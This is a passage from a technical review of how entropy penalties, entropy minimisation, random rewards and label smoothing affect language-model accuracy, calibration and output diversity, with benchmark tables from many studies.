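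Both mechanisms may contribute to the gains, but the published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. They also don't show that fine-tuning with the penalty makes a model better at any of these tasks than it was before.

### Comparisons that would separate the two explanations

The easiest test requires no training. Dhanakshirur and colleagues could run the untouched models on the same test problems, with the same prompts and length limits, and accept a correct final answer in any format. If the untouched models scored below 49, 53 and 42 per cent, there would be no damage for the penalty to limit. If they scored above the penalised models, as seems likely, several more comparisons would help.

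| Comparison | Expected if the penalty removes wrong outputs | Expected if it limits damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or fewer passes | The penalty still helps | Its gain shrinks as the damage does |
| Demonstrations written by the model itself | The penalty still helps | Little or no gain |
| Protecting the model's preferences without an entropy term | Smaller gain than with the penalty | Similar gain |
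| Problems solved only with the penalty | Many that the untouched model got wrong | Mostly ones it got right |
| One correct output, on a task the model already does well | No gain | A gain, if ordinary fine-tuning does damage |

The demonstrations could be solutions sampled from the original model and accepted by the verifier. They would be correct and in the model's own style, so training on them should do little damage, and most problems would still have many correct solutions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that rewriting demonstrations to be closer to what the model would write raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 11.4 to 19.1 per cent. Training on a model's own answers also tends to lower its entropy, which would confound the test somewhat.

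*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) already offers a method for protecting the model's preferences. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each demonstrated token by the probability that the model gave that token before fine-tuning. This is Dynamic Fine-Tuning with fixed token weights, which avoids most of Dynamic Fine-Tuning's feedback loop. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixing the token weights raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts by 14.8 percentage points. If PriFT matched the entropy penalty on GSM8K, it would be hard to argue that the penalty's gain came from sharpening.

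On GSM8K, the model fine-tuned with the penalty at $\lambda = 8$ solves about 45 more of the 500 problems than the model given ordinary fine-tuning. If the model could already solve nearly all of those before fine-tuning, the penalty would mostly be preserving old abilities. Dhanakshirur and colleagues could test this by running the original model once and using the answers they already have to count which problems change from wrong to right.

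A run with the entropy penalty and no cross-entropy term would also be informative, since lowering a model's entropy can raise its accuracy even without demonstrations.

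## Lowering entropy without demonstrations

If training that only lowers entropy makes a model more accurate, the gain can't come from demonstrations. Several groups tried such training in 2025, mostly on Qwen models, and reported large improvements.

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimisation for classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so few examples lie between them. Lowering the classifier's entropy on unlabelled examples then moves the decision boundary into the gap. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) links this to the principle that a decision boundary should avoid regions with many examples. If the classes overlap, lowering entropy makes the classifier certain about examples that could belong to either class. Even with a gap, the classifier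 needs the labelled examples to learn which class is on which side. A language model trained without any answers has to rely instead on what it learned earlier.

### Three ways to lower a model's entropy

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests three methods. The first has the model write an answer to each prompt, then trains it to lower the entropy of the next-token distributions along that answer. This is the penalty of Dhanakshirur and colleagues without the cross-entropy term, measured along the model's own text. The second is reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward, which also steers the model towards answers it can write with little uncertainty. The third leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the logits before each token is drawn, using 5 to 15 gradient steps to lower the entropy to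 a floor of 0.1 to 0.5 nats.

The two training methods used 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 programming prompts. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on two programming benchmarks for Eurus-2-7B-SFT.

| Training | Correct answers used in training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 25.7 | 18.3 |
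| Reinforcement learning on correctness | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning to lower entropy | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement learning to lower entropy | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |

Lowering entropy came within a point of the best method that used correct answers. But the reinforcement-learning runs had some supervision, because Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop them.

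Adjusting the logits had smaller effects. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.5 to 42.0 per cent on mathematics, while lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens gave 43.3. Neither method changes the most probable token, so both should score close to greedy decoding, which scored 40.8. Some of the difference is probably noise. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, adjusting the logits raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 4.6 to 10.7 per cent, or from three to seven of the 65 main problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.2 per cent.

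Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lower its entropy mostly failed. Its average on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.6 per cent to between 19.9 and 20.5, compared with 25.6 for reinforcement learning on correct answers. On one benchmark it lost three to four points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained at most 0.4 points at predicting whether a particular person would agree with a statement, given other statements about that person. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model whose confidence correlates with correctness.

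All three methods also discourage harmless variation in wording. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduced Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which avoids this by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Each answer's reward is the fraction of samples that fall in its group. EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 33.7 to 51.6 per cent, again without using correct answers in training.

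### How much of the gain is format

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, minimized the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single prompt, using only ten updates. The prompt was a problem about finding the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 53.0 to 78.8 per cent, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 29.2 to 51.1. The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from one problem without its answer. Gao and colleagues describe the method as a way of shaping the model's output distribution rather than a way of learning.

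A developer shouldn't expect the same result from a single run. Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models because the outcome varies so much, with average scores differing by up to a factor of two between random seeds. They chose a sampling temperature that gave high peaks, and they picked a prompt on which the model's attempts were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which requires knowing the answer. The gains on other models were also smaller:

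| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained by reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 39.1 |

Such training brings out the expected answer format, among other things. Benchmarks often count an answer only if the model puts it in a box. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence and, during training, counted its right answers to the MATH-500 problems with and without the correct format.

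| Updates | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The published totals of right and wrong answers after 40 updates are swapped. On a benchmark that requires the box, the model's score would rise by 28 problems after 20 updates, although the model found two fewer right answers than before.

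Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which does much worse when the prompt follows the official chat template. Reinforcement learning mostly brought the model back to its greedy-decoding score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

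In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that better formatting doesn't fully explain the gains from lowering entropy. Their method, RENT, also uses negative entropy as the reward, and they compared it with a reward for correct format alone. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 76.2 to 77.4 per cent with the format reward and to 82.3 per cent with RENT. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it rose from 11.0 to 15.6 per cent with the format reward and to 27.0 per cent with RENT.

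But RENT trained on the same problems it was tested on, without their answers. Only the GSM8K benchmark had separate test problems, and there five of the six models scored within a percentage point of their scores with the format reward. The sixth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 49.2 per cent with RENT and 39.3 with the format reward.

These results include the two models that Dhanakshirur and colleagues fine-tuned. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.5 per cent on GSM8K before RENT and 74.8 after, so lowering its entropy barely helped. The entropy penalty's nine-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K must therefore depend on something that training on demonstrations did to the model. The two papers use different prompts and decoding, but the 74.5 per cent baseline is further evidence that fine-tuning lowered this model's accuracy.

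### What happens with longer training

The gains from lowering entropy rarely last. Gao and colleagues saw accuracy peak after about ten updates while entropy kept falling. When Zhang and colleagues trained several base models on 7,500 problems, accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below the starting point, but Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Instruct models gained little or nothing.

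Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often occur at uncertain points in a solution. In Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the frequency of these words fell from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent within 40 updates. At first, using fewer of them helps a rambling model finish its answer, but later the model settles too quickly on its first idea.

He and colleagues tuned five such rewards separately and found the same rise and fall with all of them. Even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. With the two rewards based on entropy, the models learned to repeat themselves, because repeated text is easy to predict and so lowers the average entropy per token. Repetition can't lower a penalty measured on demonstrations, because the model can't change the demonstration text.

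The two groups reached different conclusions about which models benefit, but they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the early gain. They blended the weights of a base model and its Instruct version, and the blends with higher initial entropy improved more. He and colleagues measured how long training stayed stable, and found that base models failed sooner than their fine-tuned versions despite having higher entropy. Both findings may be right, because a base model with poor formatting has more to gain at first, while a model with more reliable answers can train for longer.

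He et al. found that training remained stable on up to 128 problems but failed on 512 or more. This may explain why RENT did well on small benchmarks.

### Raising entropy and rewarding at random

Raising entropy can produce gains of similar size. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one prompt with an entropy bonus and no reward for correctness. After 60 updates, accuracy on MATH-500 with greedy decoding rose from 39.8 to 63.8 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues note that training only to raise entropy eventually breaks the model. Still, if raising and lowering entropy can both add more than 20 points, a gain on a Qwen mathematics model is weak evidence that lower entropy caused it.

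Random rewards also improve these models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to its answers. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

One explanation is that the training algorithm favours likely tokens. It limits how far an update can change a token's probability, typically to 20 per cent in either direction. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. A token at 0.5, by contrast, is held between 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards can therefore push likely tokens further up. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues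 (2026) confirm that this limit lowers entropy under random rewards, but find that lower entropy alone isn't enough to improve a model.

Another explanation is that Qwen models had seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model never did this on a newer benchmark. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained it on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady gains.

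Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards and tested them on synthetic arithmetic. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training on more selective data. When both were trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier version 0.6, although the best of 16 runs took the later version from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a later paper on the one-prompt method, also reports substantial gains for a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data excluded test problems.

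The same sharpening can also do harm. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts improved Qwen models. But with 100 such prompts, random rewards lowered the entropy of an OLMo 3 model, and its accuracy on GSM8K collapsed, though it kept its other abilities. The paper's explanation is that Qwen already gave correct lines of reasoning higher probability.

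### When sharpening helps

He and colleagues prove this dependence for a reward based on majority votes. The model samples several answers to a prompt, and training rewards those that agree with the most common one. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. The policy that is optimal for the current reward raises it to

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a term that keeps the model close to its previous version. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.73. If the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches one, whether or not it is right.

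To test whether this happens in real training, they trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding answers that the model gave a high probability. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Sharpening therefore helps on a set of problems if the model's most probable answer is right more often than a sampled one. Suppose a model has a 0.4 probability of answering each of two problems correctly. On the first, three wrong answers have a probability of 0.2 each. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and another has 0.1. The table shows the probability of a correct answer after raising all the probabilities to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1.

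| Power | First problem | Second problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57% | 38% | 48% |
| 4 | 84% | 29% | 57% |
| 8 | 99% | 14% | 57% |
| 16 | 100% | 3% | 51% |
| Most probable answer only | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises and then falls, although the model's ranking of answers never changes. Sharpening removes the errors on the first problem because they are scattered, but on the second they are concentrated on one wrong answer, which sharpening makes nearly certain. If every problem were like the second, sharpening would reduce accuracy from 40 per cent to zero.

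A developer with a verifier can test the condition by comparing the model's accuracy under greedy decoding and under sampling, since greedy decoding roughly approximates the most probable answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model of Dhanakshirur and colleagues was more accurate with greedy decoding than with sampling, so sharpening should improve its accuracy under sampling. The condition can hold even if the model isn't calibrated, that is, even if its probabilities don't match its rate of success.

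Sharpening the answer distribution for each problem separately cannot raise greedy accuracy, because the most probable answer stays the same. But training on one problem also affects others. He et al. trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and the greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. On larger data sets, such side effects can accumulate and lower accuracy. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a loop in which training on wrong majority answers makes later majority answers less accurate, until performance collapses. Excluding wrong majority answers kept training stable, but that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

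## Overconfidence and the case for penalising certainty

Sharpening can make a model more accurate but its probabilities less trustworthy. If a model gives every answer a probability of 0.99 but is right only 58 per cent of the time, a user can't rely on the 0.99 when deciding which answers to check. Researchers who reward entropy mostly want to prevent this unjustified certainty.

### Low entropy and overconfidence

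A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.7 are right. It is overconfident if fewer are right. Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, while calibration also depends on which answers are right. The table shows four models answering two-option questions.

| Model | Probability of its answer | Entropy (nats) | Answers that are right | Verdict |
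|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.06 | 99% | Calibrated |
| B | 0.99 | 0.06 | 70% | Overconfident by 29 points |
| C | 0.60 | 0.67 | 60% | Calibrated |
| D | 0.60 | 0.67 | 50% | Overconfident by 10 points |

Model D is overconfident even though its entropy is close to the maximum of 0.69. An entropy bonus would improve B but make A worse.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 per cent of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.65 and gets 70 per cent right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 10 points. A low error doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. A model that is right on 58 per cent of questions and always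 gives a confidence of 0.58 has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in its answers to a set of two-choice questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce its cross-entropy from 0.696 to 0.673, and a well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement.

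An entropy penalty reverses this incentive. At $\lambda = 1$, the same correction raises the total loss from 1.31 to 1.35, because entropy rises by more than cross-entropy falls. The argument is also weaker for ordinary fine-tuning, which repeats a small set of examples, whereas pretraining text is mostly new to the model. As the model becomes certain of the repeated examples, the training loss keeps falling.

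### Rewarding entropy to prevent overfitting

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, trained networks for image classification, language modelling, translation and speech recognition with the loss

$$-\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

They call the second term a confidence penalty, but it is an entropy bonus.

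They aimed to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. They regard the probabilities of wrong labels as part of what a network has learned. For a picture of a BMW, a probability of $10^{-3}$ for "Audi" and $10^{-9}$ for "carrot" is better than the reverse. A network that becomes certain of every training label loses such distinctions.

The entropy bonus lowered perplexity on newspaper text from 78.4 to 74.7 and the error rate on handwritten digits from 1.28 to 1.17 per cent. In translation it added 1.3 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, but it gave no gain when the network also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Pereyra and colleagues measured accuracy on these tasks, not calibration. They call a network overconfident when it places all its probability on one class in the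 training set, so their definition includes networks that are certain and correct.

A bonus and a penalty can both raise accuracy because the training differs so much. These networks started from random weights and made 55 passes over the newspaper text and 300 over one set of images, so they had many chances to memorise. Dhanakshirur and colleagues start from a capable model and make three passes.

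Label smoothing is a related remedy that changes the target instead of adding an entropy term. The demonstrated token gets a target probability of $1-s$, and the remaining $s$ goes to all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary equally, so the loss becomes

$$-(1-s)\log p(y) - \frac{s}{K}\sum_{v} \log p(v)$$

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) prove in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* that label smoothing rules out sparse outputs. A token with probability zero has a log-probability of minus infinity, which makes the loss infinite. They consider this a flaw, because part of learning a language is learning which sequences should never occur. The support-penalty theorem's schedule, applied to a softmax, adds the log-probabilities of all answers to the loss, whereas label smoothing subtracts them.

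Meister and colleagues recommend the confidence penalty over label smoothing because it stays finite when some probabilities are zero. The advantage is smaller than the proof implies, because the slope of entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so minimising the loss still leaves every token with some probability. In translation models with nearly the same entropy, 54 per cent of words had a probability below $e^{-10}$ with the confidence penalty, compared with 38 per cent with label smoothing. Below $e^{-15}$, the shares were 0.7 and 0.0 per cent.

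With careful tuning, the two methods gave similar translations. On one German–English data set, the BLEU score was 35.7 without either method, 37.2 with label smoothing and 37.5 with the confidence penalty. A model's entropy predicted its score better than the choice of method did. But these scores come from search methods that look for a probable translation. Plain sampling gave very different results:

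| Entropy, as a share of the maximum | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 32.8 | 26.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 33.6 | 15.2 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 33.6 | 11.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 33.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 33.1 | 1.5 |

With label smoothing at a rate of 0.1, a model that matched its target exactly would draw a random token from the whole vocabulary one time in ten. About 88 per cent of its 20-token sentences would contain at least one such token. Dhanakshirur and colleagues want to remove this stray probability.

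### Longer training can hurt when many attempts are allowed

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, give a different reason to limit certainty. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH with ordinary cross-entropy, and the model learned to give the answer without writing out any working. They then sampled up to about 4,000 answers to each of 500 test problems and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right.

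| Passes over the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With more training, the model solved more problems when given one attempt (pass@1) but far fewer when given many. The probability it assigned to its greedy answer rose with each epoch, but after the fourth, only a small share of its highly confident answers were right. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern: its pass@1 rose from 5.9 to 7.9 per cent, while its pass@4,000 fell from 84.2 to 65.9 per cent.

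The 8-billion-parameter model's pass@4,000 on AIME 2024 fell from 80.5 to 35.8 per cent over the four passes, but some of the early success was guesswork. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,000 uniformly random guesses would solve 98 per cent of the problems. A user who can compare each guess with the right answer doesn't need the model. Many attempts are useful when a verifier, such as a unit test or proof checker, can check them without knowing the answer.

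### Why the best level of confidence depends on the number of attempts

On a single problem, raising the chance of success in one attempt also raises the chance of success in many. If the model gives the correct answers a total probability of $p$, its chance of producing at least one correct answer in $N$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, which rises with $p$.

Improving a model's success rate in one attempt can conflict with improving it over many attempts only when there are at least two problems. Chen and colleagues compare two models on two problems. The first is certain of the right answer to one problem and of a wrong answer to the other. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on both. The first model solves half of the problems however many attempts it makes. The second solves 10 per cent on average in one attempt, but it overtakes the first at seven attempts and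 reaches 99.5 per cent at fifty.

More generally, rank a model's answers to each problem by probability. Let $p_i$ be the share of problems on which the answer at rank $i$ is right, and let $x_i$ be the probability that the policy gives it. The policy fails on all $N$ attempts with probability

$$\sum_i p_i (1-x_i)^N$$

For $N = 1$, the policy minimises this by putting all its probability on the answer that is most often right. For larger $N$, adding probability to that answer soon brings little benefit, because the policy will almost certainly sample it anyway, and the other answers need some probability to be sampled at all.

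Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best probability to assign to the top answer, and both bounds fall as $N$ grows. Suppose the top answer is right on half of the problems and the next two are each right on a quarter.

| Attempts | Lower bound | Best probability for the top answer | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
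| 100 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The bounds require only that answers with higher probability are right at least as often as those with lower probability. Chen and colleagues call this approximate calibration, but it is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense, because a model can rank its answers well and still be very overconfident.

### Training for many attempts

Their remedy is direct coverage optimisation (DCO), which replaces the probability of the demonstrated answer in the loss with the probability that at least one of $N$ samples matches it:

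$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For $N = 1$ this factor is one, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For $N = 256$, it reduces the update to 88 per cent of its cross-entropy size when the answer has probability 0.001, 21 per cent at 0.01 and 0.3 per cent at 0.03. Training therefore almost stops raising an answer's probability once the answer is likely to appear in 256 attempts. Dynamic Fine-Tuning instead weakens the updates for improbable tokens.

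DCO mostly affects easy problems, on which the model becomes confident first. Near the end of the first epoch, further cross-entropy training on MATH's easiest problems was already lowering pass@256. Each value of $N$ in the loss worked best when the model had a similar number of attempts at test time, and no single value was best for every number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write formal proofs, which a proof checker can verify without a reference answer. On the MiniF2F benchmark, the model trained with cross-entropy solved 37.4 per cent of problems in 4,000 attempts, and the model trained with DCO solved 38.7 per cent. Applying the DCO factor to each proof step instead of the whole proof raised the DCO result to 39.5 per cent at the best setting. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different settings gave 43.6 per cent, compared with 39.5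 per cent for the cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts. Five cross-entropy models with different random seeds would have been a fairer comparison, since separately trained models fail on different problems.

The effect is milder when the model learns from worked solutions. The probability of a final answer is then the sum of the probabilities of every solution that leads to it. Chen and colleagues estimate this sum from 64 sampled solutions per problem and skip problems that the model already solves more than about a tenth of the time. The sampling takes roughly ten times as much computation as the training step.

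| Passes | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | DCO | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

With cross-entropy, pass@64 levels off after the third epoch instead of collapsing, and the model's confidence in its most common answer grows only slightly. DCO ends 3.4 points above cross-entropy at 64 attempts but 2.1 points below it at one.

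### Which users an entropy penalty serves

To compare the two prescriptions, suppose each problem has two possible answers and the first is right 70 per cent of the time, but the model can't tell which problems are the exceptions. The table shows where the model would settle under each loss with unlimited data, if it starts out favouring the first answer.

| Loss | Probability of the first answer | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@10 |
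|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.60 | 54.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 58.0% | 79.0% | 99.2% |
| Entropy penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.90 | 66.0% | 75.0% | 89.5% |
| Entropy penalty, $\lambda = 8$ | 0.99 | 69.6% | 70.6% | 72.9% |

The entropy penalty is best for one sampled attempt and worst for ten. Only cross-entropy gives a calibrated model, and here it is also the best choice for exactly two attempts. Greedy decoding would score 70 per cent with any of the four losses, so in this example a developer who wants a single answer can train with cross-entropy and keep the model calibrated without losing accuracy.

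Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single-attempt accuracy. They leave open whether lower entropy still helps with majority voting, tree search or picking the best of several answers. They sampled eight answers to each GSM8K problem but report only the average accuracy. Pass@8 could be calculated from the same samples for every penalty strength they tried with sampling, but it would not measure whether the penalty also reduces useful variety among correct answers.

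### Calibration after fine-tuning

Instruction tuning usually makes calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points on average when the tuned models used their chat format, but the calibration error rose by 15.8 points. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the error rose from 6 to 42 points. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found growing overconfidence in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

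These comparisons can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because developers often follow it with reinforcement learning. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the version of Llama 2 trained on human preferences was more sensitive to the wording of a question than its base model was. A user could therefore get a confident answer to one phrasing and a different answer to another.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, isolated supervised fine-tuning. They trained the same base models with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The table gives MMLU results for one of their three training sets.

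| Model | Accuracy, without → with smoothing | Calibration error, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 → 60.3% | 9.6 → 2.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1 → 64.6% | 5.0 → 1.2 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3 → 53.1% | 34.1 → 2.0 points |

Smoothing helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models less. Huang and colleagues argue that small models with large vocabularies can't concentrate their probability enough to become overconfident. But Gemma 2 2B, which is also small and has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, had the largest error and improved the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap on its logits, though a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach. All their tests are multiple choice, so the results don't show how this much smoothing would affect a sampled 300-token solution.

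Dhanakshirur and colleagues report no calibration measure for the entropy penalty, but their accuracy figures provide indirect evidence. On GSM8K at $\lambda = 8$, greedy decoding beat sampling by only 0.9 points, compared with 10.9 points after ordinary fine-tuning. The small gap suggests that repeated samples nearly always give the same answer, even on the 42 per cent of problems that the model gets wrong. A calibrated model could also have a small gap if its answers varied only on the problems it got wrong, but that seems unlikely under a penalty that lowers entropy without regard to correctness.

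Ordinary fine-tuning may leave little calibration to protect when models reason step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of answers in the largest group. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably when they reasoned step by step. To explain this, they propose that a model can learn calibrated answers only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each one.

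### How overconfidence harms users

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a law firm has a person check every answer with a confidence below 90 per cent. The first model is calibrated. It gives 600 answers at 95 per cent confidence, of which 570 are right, and 400 at 57.5 per cent, of which 230 are right. The firm checks those 400 answers, catches 170 errors and misses the other 30. The second model gives every answer 97 per cent confidence, so the firm checks none and misses all 200 errors. Rescaling 97 to 80 per cent would make the second model calibrated on average, but every answer would still have the same confidence, so the firm couldn't use it to choose which answers to check.

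Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the overconfidence problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for the percentage chance that each of a question's four options was right. The calibration error of these percentages was 68 points for the instruction-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with 40 for its base model. Since exactly one option is right, an error above 50 points is possible only if the four percentages add up to well over 100 on average.

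Models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

Common benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a blind guess then always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. Pass@1, the measure on which the entropy penalty looks best, also scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

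Training with a verifier can lower entropy selectively. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several answers to each prompt during reinforcement learning. It rewards correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and incorrect ones for disagreeing with them. This concentrates probability where the model is right and spreads it where the model is wrong, which an entropy penalty can't do.

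## Diversity collapse in supervised fine-tuning

Diversity collapse is a drop in the variety of a model's outputs during fine-tuning. An ideal training loss would remove only incorrect outputs and keep the variety among correct ones, but the common measures of variety make it hard to tell whether a given loss does this.

### Wording, meaning and method

Researchers usually measure variety in wording with Self-BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a model's answers to the same prompt share. A low score means varied wording. To measure variety in meaning, they convert each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model and average the distances between the vectors.

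Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows a model through its training for reasoning. On creative-writing prompts, a score for distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning between outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model wrote more similar stories in more varied words.

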